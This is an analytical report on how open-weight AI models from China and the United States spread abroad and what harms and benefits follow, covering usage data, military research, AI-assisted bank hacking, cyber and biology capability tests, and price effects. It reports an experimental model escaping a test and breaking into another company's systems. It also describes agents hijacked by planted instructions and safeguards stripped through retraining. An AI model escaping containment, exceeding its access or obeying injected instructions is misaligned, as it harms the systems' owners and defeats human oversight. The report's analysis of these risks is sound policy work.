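OpenRouter is an American company that lets software send requests to many different models through one account. It counts the tokens that each model processes, so its figures measure use rather than downloads. Lambert and Brand found that, on its monthly lists of the ten most used open models, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. Llama's share fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, when no Llama model was in the top ten, although people may still have been using Llama models.

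DeepSeek does far better on this measure than on downloads. It had only 128 million downloads by January 2026, about a quarter of Llama's total in March. But its models processed 31 per cent of the tokens on the January list, down from 76 per cent in June 2025. Shares on OpenRouter can change quickly because a customer can switch models by editing a line of code. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, published a model in December 2025 and had 27 per cent of the tokens a month later.

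These shares leave out closed models. A December 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz included them, and found that Chinese open models averaged about 13 per cent of tokens over the year and reached nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. Those percentages are shares of OpenRouter's traffic, although *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025) reported the peak as a share of the world's AI use. In the week to 22 November 2026, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 53 per cent, according to figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. That count covers Chinese models in general, so it may include some with closed weights.

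OpenRouter's customers are not typical users of AI. A company that has a contract with Anthropic or Google has little need for an intermediary, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejects OpenRouter's data partly because they over-represent models that are hard to reach in other ways. Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), software agents sent 79 per cent of tokens in November 2026, up from 19 per cent in December 2025. An agent may call a model many times to finish one task and reread its own work at each step, so a few programmers who use agents heavily can account for more tokens than a very large number of people who occasionally ask a chatbot questions.

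### Which countries the users are in

Hugging Face's public download counts do not show where a request came from. Even if they did, a company in Brazil could make its request from a data centre in Virginia. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, and many Chinese developers use ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba, so most of Qwen's recorded downloads may well come from outside China. But Chinese developers also reach Hugging Face through mirror sites, and nobody has published a reliable breakdown of Chinese and foreign downloads.

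Scientific papers offer a way round this problem because authors state where they work. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched the full text of 21 million articles for the names of models. One classifier removed false matches, such as papers about solar energy that seemed to mention a model called SOLAR. A second judged whether the authors had used the model or only mentioned it. To train this second classifier, Dunivin checked a DeepSeek model against 150 passages labelled by hand, then used it to label 1,500 more. The classifier agreed with DeepSeek's labels in 89 per cent of cases. A third classifier removed statements about using AI to write the paper. This left 157,446 papers, published between January 2023 and June 2026, whose authors had used language models in their research.

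Dunivin then looked at the papers that used only one family of models, reasoning that these researchers had chosen a tool and were not comparing products. OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 81 per cent of these papers in 2023 and 44 per cent in the first half of 2026. By then Qwen had reached 22 per cent, ahead of Llama at 8.6 per cent and DeepSeek at 3 per cent. Chinese models made up about 60 per cent of the open-weight use.

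Dunivin's results differ by where the papers' authors were based. Adjusted for differences between papers, 37.1 per cent of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2 per cent of those with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0 and 18.5 per cent. Scientists outside China therefore still used non-Chinese open models about twice as often as Chinese ones, and a large part of Qwen's lead in science came from use within China. This is probably the most informative result in any of these studies for judging effects abroad. It covers only scientists, though, and papers published in early 2026 often report work done with 2025 models.

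The best country-level evidence of use by the general public comes from web traffic. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) estimated visits from 135 countries to the main American and Chinese chatbot sites. The Chinese share rose from 3 to 13 per cent within two months, mostly because of DeepSeek's R1. By August 2025 it had fallen to about 6 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for American sites, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. Chinese sites passed 20 per cent of visits in 11 countries and gained most in developing countries and those with close ties to Beijing.

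Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Microsoft estimates AI use from data its software collects, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. The report puts DeepSeek's market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* adds about 25 per cent for Iran, 23 per cent for Syria, and 11 to 14 per cent for Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. American companies offer limited or no service in several of the countries where DeepSeek's share is highest. Belarus and Cuba also have few AI users, so even a large share there means a small number of people.

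Both studies measure web traffic, which is the wrong measure for judging a policy on weights. Someone in Minsk who opens DeepSeek's website is using DeepSeek's servers, and could do so even if the company had never released its weights. Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's spread to its open licence, its free chatbot and promotion in Africa with Huawei, but its data cannot show how much each contributed. Web traffic also leaves out everyone who runs a downloaded model or uses a local product built on one.

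The two kinds of use differ widely in South Korea. Microsoft found very little use of DeepSeek's service there. But when the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea examined 1,845 models that accounts based in South Korea had published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, it found that 49.3 per cent were built on Chinese models, 35.9 per cent on American models and 14.9 per cent on Korean ones. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, also in Global Times, takes these numbers from the Korean press. Of the 1,845 models, 864 were built on Qwen. The Chinese share had been 1.2 per cent in 2023 and 22 per cent in 2025. Koreans who never visit a Chinese website may therefore use products built on Chinese models, although a published model is not yet a product, and the study doesn't show how many of the 1,845 have users.

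### National programmes

Governments and public institutes announce the models they build, so their choices are easier to follow. AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch but built later versions on foreign weights. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Rio de Janeiro's city model are also built on foreign weights. A public research institute in Athens built Meltemi, a Greek-language model, on Mistral 7B in 2024, then built its successor, Krikri, on Llama 3.1. In the United Arab Emirates, a state-founded university built K2 Think, a model for mathematical and scientific reasoning, on Qwen2.5 in 2025.

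The Indian government backed the company Sarvam to build a national model. In 2025 Sarvam published a model for Indian languages built on one from Mistral. In November 2026 it faced a backlash in India for selling access to DeepSeek (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). An Indian customer of that service would be using a Chinese model through an Indian supplier, so a count of visits to Chinese websites would miss that use.

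These announcements show that foreign weights reached a country and that someone there paid to adapt them. They rarely include the number of users. Successful projects are also overrepresented, since an institute that tries a foreign model and gives up has little reason to announce it.

### Companies

The evidence of use is most detailed for the United States, which counts as abroad when the policy in question is China's. Much of that evidence comes from what Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, told the two House committees.

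Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. These are among the few published figures on how downloaded models are used. Download counts don't measure this use, because Airbnb needs to download each model only once.

DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each of which had cost at least $5,000 to run. Together they cost at least $125,000, which is very little for a company of that size, though the actual total may be much higher. Replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash could drop most of the others almost at once. The number of models a company has deployed is therefore a poor measure of how much it depends on them.

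Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code. Cursor's customers around the world were therefore using a derivative of a Chinese model under an American name, which the public learned only after an independent developer identified the base model. Anysphere has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", but Constantin notes that the company has made no decision and set no date.

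Spending records would not show this use either. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee say that a company can download a model once, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing where it came from. They recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help researchers and officials.

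The committees call their cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive had already said in 2025 that the company used Qwen for customer service, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had halved its AI spending by moving more staff to Kimi and to Z.ai's GLM models. An opinion article, Yicai Global's *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*, adds that the legal AI company Harvey trained its first in-house model from Kimi K3, and that Thomson Reuters reportedly spent $40 million building one on Qwen. These examples show that large American firms use Chinese models for real work, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't show what proportion of firms do.

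They also leave out most of the world. A congressional committee can request an American company's records, and reporters follow what its executives say, but a logistics firm in Lagos or a clinic in Dhaka that runs Qwen on its own computer gets no such attention. A government's release policy may make the most difference in the countries that government knows least about.

### Which models people can run

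A user also needs a machine that can hold the model. Qwen3-0.6B has 600 million parameters, which take up about 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a phone. Llama 3.1 8B needs 16 gigabytes, or about four if compressed to half a byte per parameter, and runs on an ordinary laptop. DeepSeek-R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which saves computation, but all of them must be in memory. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte data-centre processors can hold. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI models, for Kimi K3.

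People mostly download models small enough to run on the hardware they have. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about 75 per cent of tracked downloads. By May 2026, the most downloaded model on their lists was a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters that can interpret images. It had 207 million downloads, more than eight times as many as DeepSeek-R1. Qwen accounted for 44 per cent of downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and DeepSeek for 47 per cent of downloads of models with more than 250 billion.

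Most of the billion downloads of Chinese models are of small ones, which can summarise a document or answer a customer but can't do what Kimi K3 does. The total therefore doesn't mean that a billion people, or even a million, are running something close to the best AI on their own machines. Any estimate of harm or benefit abroad has to begin with the size of the model.

To adjust for model size, Lambert and Brand propose dividing a model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. A score of 1 means the two have equal downloads. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout. By May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had 38 million downloads, compared with 25 million for DeepSeek-R1, which had been available for seven months longer. China's lead is thus mainly in small models, where Qwen dominates, and American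 developers can still attract many downloads when they release a strong medium-sized model.

People without the hardware to run a large open model can use one through a hosting company. This is probably how most users outside big organisations reach Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's largest models, and it explains how DeepSeek's models can have few downloads but process many tokens. Hosting also restores some of the control that is lost when weights are published. A user in Nairobi may then depend on the rules of Kenya, the host's country and the developer's country.

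### Models with two countries of origin

Counts of downloads by country of origin assign each model to one country, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek published with R1 in January 2025, was developed in both the United States and China. Meta trained the underlying model, Llama 3.3 70B, in the United States and published its weights. DeepSeek then trained Llama to reproduce about 800,000 examples, a method called distillation. Most of the examples were problems that DeepSeek's own models had solved step by step, and DeepSeek kept only the solutions with acceptable answers. The resulting model solved 70 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics contest, compared with 80 per cent for R1, which has about ten times as many parameters.

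The model's general knowledge and command of language came mostly from Meta's weights, and its long, careful reasoning came from DeepSeek. DeepSeek could not have made it without those weights, and the model remains subject to Meta's licence. By May 2026 it had 4.6 million downloads. A 32-billion-parameter version that DeepSeek made from Qwen by the same method had 24.7 million, so Meta's weights helped spread R1's reasoning but were not essential to its spread.

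China is the releasing country for a model that DeepSeek built on one of Meta's, because DeepSeek published the weights. *The ATOM Report* likewise assigns the downloads to China. A count of derivatives based on parent tags would credit the same model to the United States if DeepSeek filled in the tag. *Economies of Open Intelligence* traces some of its figures through the chain of parents to the original developer, which would also lead to Meta. If a company in Seoul trained the model further on Korean text, classifying it by publisher would make it Korean and tracing it to the original developer would still make it American, but neither method would record China's part in it.

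Chinese models may also contain American work that no tag records. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, assessed in September 2026 that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale campaigns to distil closed American models. The developers would have trained on those models' answers, as DeepSeek did when it trained Llama on answers from its own models, but they would have done so without permission. The House committees also cite a Forbes report that American firms sell Chinese laboratories about $500 million worth of training data a year. Neither claim shows how much of any particular model's ability came from the United States. If Moonshot was one of the six, its model from which Cursor, an American company, derived Composer 2 had learned partly from American models.

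## Harms that fall outside the releasing country

People abroad who download a model sometimes use it to hurt others, and a model can also harm its own users. For some of these harms, investigators have traced a real event to a particular model. For others, testers have shown only that a model could cause the harm, or officials have predicted that it will.

| Harm | Who acts | Who suffers | Evidence |
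|---|---|---|---|
| Military and police use | Armed forces, arms makers and police abroad | Their adversaries, and the people they police | Observed research; use in service unknown |
| Intrusion and theft | Criminals and state hackers | Organisations and their customers anywhere | One well-documented campaign; capability tests |
| Abusive images | People using altered image models | Children | Observed events |
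| Biological weapons | A hypothetical attacker | Potentially everyone | Capability tests and forecasts |
| Censored or insecure models | The developer, or an attacker who exploits a weakness | Users abroad | Official tests |
| Costly dependence | The developer or its government | Organisations that adopt the model | Forecast, mostly by analogy |

### Military use

Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built a tool called ChatBIT on a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). The six researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. They trained the model on 100,000 military dialogue records to process intelligence and answer questions on military subjects. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning,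 simulation training and command decisions, but did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

ChatBIT's known abilities are modest. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, it beat Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative, on two measures that score an answer by how much of its wording matches a reference answer. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not, but a search engine could also have provided that description. A model trained on military texts should beat one of the same size that wasn't on military questions, so the result is not strong evidence of ability, even though Vicuna reportedly reached about 90 per cent of GPT-4's quality.

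Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", which bans military and espionage uses. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, said 100,000 records was tiny compared with the trillions of tokens that most models learn from, and questioned what the researchers had achieved. They probably had added little, as Pineau suggested, but they could manage with so few records because Meta had already done the expensive training.

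It is also unclear which Llama model they used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. The Jamestown Foundation says the Llama model was trained on one trillion tokens, which also fits the first Llama. If ChatBIT came from the leaked copy of that model, it resulted more from weak security than from a decision to publish.

Other Chinese researchers used Llama 2, according to the same two accounts. A team at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence conglomerate, used it to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second system handled moment-to-moment tactics. In a simulation, the combination raised the jammer's score by 25 to 31 per cent. A team under Norinco, a US-sanctioned arms maker, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops. These simulations and papers show only that military laboratories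 found Llama useful for experiments, although the Jamestown Foundation concludes that such work is improving China's defence capabilities. The papers all date from 2024, and a Chinese laboratory starting today could choose a strong Chinese model instead.

A better radar jammer in China would threaten American pilots as well as Taiwanese and Japanese ones, so the US government has a reason to weigh that harm even if it cares only about Americans. Researchers in Yueqing, a city in eastern China, have studied how Llama could help the police there draw on social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records to decide where to send officers. If it worked, the people under closer watch would be the city's residents, who have no say in American policy, and a US government that cared only about Americans would have no similar reason to weigh the harm to them.

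### Cybercrime and intrusion

Between late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) called the attacks the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

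The American security firm CrowdStrike found servers used in a campaign against South Korean financial institutions and described them in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source Chinese tool that uses AI to probe computer systems for weaknesses, according to Yonhap's *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The main model was DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which has open weights, but the attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CrowdStrike believes, with moderate confidence, that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, but nobody has confirmed the attacker's identity.

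An open-weight model was therefore used in a real crime abroad, but publishing its weights may have made no difference. Yonhap does not report whether the attacker ran V4.1-Flash from a downloaded copy or through DeepSeek's own service. If the attacker used the service, the model would have been available even if DeepSeek had kept the weights secret, and DeepSeek could have closed the account. ARTEX is a "harness", software that lets a model run code and act on files, and it may have mattered as much as the model. Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed for *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, believes that much of the danger lies in the harness.

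The harm to Koreans is hard to measure in money. Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell 3 per cent, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October (Park 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). The drop is at most a sign of alarm, because depositors still have the money they withdraw, and they withdraw it for many reasons. The clearer harms are the loss of privacy and the extra money that banks are now spending on security.

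Stronger open models could do more damage than this. In July 2026, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for publishing the weights.

In one test, ExploitBench, Kimi K3 had to turn each of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript into a working attack. With credit for partial progress, it scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never completed the last stage, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models completed it for 20 flaws on average.

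Another test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help once someone had told it to and given it initial access.

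Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way through that its designers had built in. With only one success in ten runs, the true success rate could be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and an attacker can try again after a failed run.

Open-weight models can make attempted attacks so cheap that a criminal can afford many failures. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long run on the same simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far than the others. It also refused a few tasks in a separate set of tests, so the testers asked again. The most likely victims are organisations with old systems and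 no security staff, such as small clinics and town councils, in any country.

Open models soon surpassed the results for Kimi K3. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed American model. Mythos Preview's developer had withheld it from general release five months earlier because it considered the model too dangerous. The developer reporting the comparison competes with Z.ai, but the US standards agency NIST judged Z.ai's model the most capable open model at hacking so far.

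Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3's successor less useful to attackers. It removed material related to hacking from the model's training text and from the exercises that it practised on, but kept general programming, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it did not want to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its in-house test asks models to find and exploit software flaws, and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

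| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next, and the cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Most of the skill therefore seems to come from a general ability to read and write code, which Moonshot's customers want. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a dangerous skill so closely tied to a useful one. The cuts did keep K3.1 Pro below V4.1-Flash, an open model that attackers could already get, so on this test Moonshot did not raise the level of hacking skill available to everyone. Someone with the weights could still try to train the missing skill back in, and the test does not measure how hard that would be.

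Some people retrain open models to cause harm. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is the best-established harm from open weights, and it depends on them more clearly than the Korean thefts do, because a company that hosts an image model can block such requests. Researchers have also found text models trained for malicious tasks, and thousands more whose safeguards had been removed by further training. Removing a model's safeguards hurts nobody by itself, and some people do it for research. The evidence does not separate victims in the releasing country from victims abroad, but both the altered models and the images can easily cross borders.

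### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons comes from tests and forecasts. In 2025, OpenAI tested how capable gpt-oss-120b could become if someone tampered with it. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that the release could add new biological capabilities to those already available.

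Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing the work, which also takes equipment, materials and practice. A model's score close to an expert's therefore does not show whether a beginner using the model could do what the expert can. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

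Filtering training data looks more promising for biological risks than for hacking. Casper and colleagues describe experiments where removing biological material from the training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous topics, and that knowledge was hard to restore by retraining. But one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss did not work, and one of the successful filters also removed many harmless documents. A model trained on less biology is also less useful to a foreign hospital or vaccine laboratory.

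An epidemic would also reach the releasing country, so its government has a selfish reason to worry, but not one in proportion to the danger. If deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about 4 per cent of the dead would be American and 17 per cent Chinese. An American or Chinese government that counted only its own citizens would ignore more than four-fifths of the deaths.

### Dependence and influence

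A foreign model can also harm the people who adopt it, even when nobody misuses it, for example by censoring its answers. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The censorship therefore mostly affects people who read Chinese, including those in Singapore and Malaysia, and a developer abroad who checked the model only in English would miss it. CAISI did not measure whether the model's answers changed anyone's opinions.

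The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee claim more broadly that a company that adopts a model also takes in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. This is plausible, but it applies to American models too, since both Llama and Qwen carry foreign assumptions for an Indonesian user.

Official evaluations have also found differences in security. In 2025, CAISI tested whether AI agents would follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to do so as agents running on leading American models. If a firm in Nairobi let such an agent read its email, a criminal might be able to steal customer records just by sending a message. The test was a simulation, however, and CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad. Confirmation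 from a country with no AI industry of its own to promote would be useful.

The House committees worry most about the cost of replacing Chinese models later, and they base their forecast on the experience with Huawei. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei's equipment, years after a congressional committee warned about it in 2012. The committees expect AI models to be harder to trace than telecom equipment, and they say replacing one can take months.

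Unlike Huawei's telecom equipment, which needs spare parts and updates from its maker, a downloaded model needs nothing from its developer and keeps working if the developer's and adopter's countries fall out. UK AISI counts this among the benefits of open weights. Beijing could keep the next version from foreigners, and adopters would then slowly fall behind. But the most likely cause of a sudden replacement cost is a ban by the adopter's own government. AI Singapore has switched between different countries' models, which shows that a skilled team can do it, but a clinic that has bought software containing a renamed model may not know that it has anything to replace.

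### Why domestic rules do not follow the file

A government's safety rules bind the developer, and they protect people only through things the developer controls. Filters that check questions and answers, for example, are separate programs that run beside the model, and someone with the weights can leave them off. A rule that developers must ban abusive customers doesn't stop people who can run the model without an account.

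Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is part of the weights, so it crosses the border with the file, but further training can undo it. The House committees say that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model. Casper and colleagues say that even harmless retraining can weaken safeguards, so a bank in Lagos that trains a model on its own records may unintentionally remove some of its protections.

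After a model's weights are released, the releasing country can still punish the publisher, but a user abroad is subject to another country's laws. Meta, for example, had few ways to enforce its licence against China's Academy of Military Science. Developers in several countries may also have altered a model before it causes harm, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable.

China's proposed export controls have the same weakness. They would restrict exports of AI tools that find security flaws, and may well cover ARTEX. But the Commerce Ministry proposed them nine days after CrowdStrike's report, when ARTEX was already public.

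China's censorship rules carry over to users abroad more than Chinese or American security rules do. Developers comply with the censorship rules partly by training a model to avoid forbidden subjects, so a user in Kuala Lumpur who downloads the model gets the censorship too, unless someone has removed it with further training.

### How much serious harm anyone has traced

Investigators have publicly traced very little serious harm to an openly released foreign model. In the Korean thefts, they identified the model but did not establish whether the attacker had downloaded it. ChatBIT has no known victims. The abusive images have real victims, but nobody has published a count by country. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues judge that harms from AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images in general are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they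 are.

This is weak evidence that little harm has happened, because few people are able to detect it. Much of the evidence that criminals and states use AI in cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own servers. When an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI could check its records and admit what had happened. No company holds such records for a downloaded model. CrowdStrike could name the models in the Korean case because the attacker had left files on a server. A more careful thief would have left no evidence of which models were used.

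If investigators could identify the model in one of every 20 attacks that use a downloaded one (an invented rate), the chance that they would identify none in 20 such attacks would be 36 per cent. A lack of identified cases would therefore be weak evidence that the 20 attacks had not happened. With 100 attacks, the chance would be under 1 per cent, so a lack of identified cases would be good evidence against harm on that scale. Nobody knows the real rate, but it is probably lowest in countries with few investigators, where a theft may never become public.

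People would notice an epidemic or a long blackout even if nobody could identify the model behind it, so it is fairly certain that open-weight models have not yet caused a large-scale catastrophe. This record is weak evidence about next year, because the first open model known to have completed UK AISI's simulated network attack did so only in July 2026.

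## Benefits that fall outside the releasing country

Benefits abroad are easier to find than harms because people who gain from a foreign model have no reason to hide it, and companies often advertise it. The benefits are still hard to measure. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that few studies examine the economic effects of open-weight models, and infers their value from research on open science and open-source software. Researchers have measured prices and scientific use fairly well and have test scores for languages, but the evidence on privacy and independence is mostly examples.

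### Lower prices

Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, reports the best-known estimate of what customers could save by using open models. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied traffic on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average and open models $0.23. At release, open models scored about 90 per cent as well as closed ones, and they usually caught up within 13 weeks, yet customers still sent closed models nearly 80 per cent of their tokens. Nagle and Yue calculated that customers who moved to a better-scoring open model would have cut their spending by more than 70 per cent. Across a world market of about $35 billion, the saving would be roughly $25 billion a year.

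Customers could have saved that money, but mostly they did not. The estimate leaves out the cost of switching, which Nagle accepts can be high, and it assumes that the whole market resembles OpenRouter, which handles about 1 per cent of spending. It also counts customers in the releasing countries as well as those abroad. Some firms have saved money by switching. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study from Italy's central bank, mentions Lindy, an American start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

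Customers can also gain without switching, because a supplier that fears losing them may cut its price. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored API prices within China since early 2025, even for customers who never used it. Those customers are mostly Chinese, so this benefit falls largely within the releasing country.

Evidence that closed providers elsewhere responded in the same way is weaker. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, compiled 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and found that prices began falling faster in May 2024. That month DeepSeek released V2 at $0.14 per million input tokens, and OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5, down from $30 for GPT-4. Du concludes that every major open release leads closed competitors to cut prices. But 62 prices are too few to separate the effects of two launches in the same month, and later prices fit the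 claim poorly. In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 for R1, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. A few months later OpenAI still charged $10 for its next large reasoning model, o3.

Open models are not always cheap, either. By Taboga's figures, running one standard set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $640 with Grok 4.5, a closed American model that was slightly less capable.

A lower price is largely a transfer from provider to customer, so the world gains only if people use AI for more things or if the cheaper model needs fewer resources. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, associates a 10 per cent lower price with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, which would make the gain almost entirely a transfer. However, that figure comes from comparing different models, and people pay more for better ones, so it does not show how use changes when all prices fall.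 Weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens to 58 trillion in the 18 months after R1, but OpenRouter was also winning customers and agents were using more tokens per task, so nobody knows how much of the new use came from cheap open models.

### Neglected languages

Adapting a model to a new language creates a new benefit rather than just transferring an existing one. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), AI Singapore built one version of SEA-LION v4 by training Google's Gemma 3 on about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

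*SEA-LION* (2025) reports that earlier SEA-LION versions built on Llama and Gemma both did better than two other models for the region, Sailor2 and SeaLLMs, on a set of tests called SEA-HELM. According to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), native speakers help plan and build each SEA-HELM dataset, and the developers write the questions in the language being tested. This avoids a common weakness of multilingual tests, which are often translated from English. But AI Singapore helped develop both SEA-HELM and the models, so independent results would be more convincing.

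The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from foreign weights, because SeaLLMs also started from them, using Qwen 2. A better comparison would be with a model that a local team trained from scratch for the same money, which would almost certainly be much worse. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) cites two projects, AfriInstruct and Lugha-Llama, that made substantial gains by adapting open models to African languages.

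These are all gains in test scores. A model that answers well in Burmese helps Burmese speakers only once someone builds a service on it that they can afford.

### Scientific work that needs the weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) looked for research that would have been impossible with a closed model. It reviewed more than 500 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models, found about 250 whose research required the weights, and compared these with 137 papers that used closed models.

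They sorted what the researchers did into eight kinds of use. Five require the weights, including training a model further on a large body of new text, compressing it and combining it with another model. Fine-tuning a model for a particular task and examining its internal workings mostly require the weights too, because companies allow only limited versions of either through an API. Only prompting, which means giving a model an input and studying its output, works about as well with a closed model. Weights also help other scientists check results, because nobody can repeat an experiment that used a hosted model once the company retires it.

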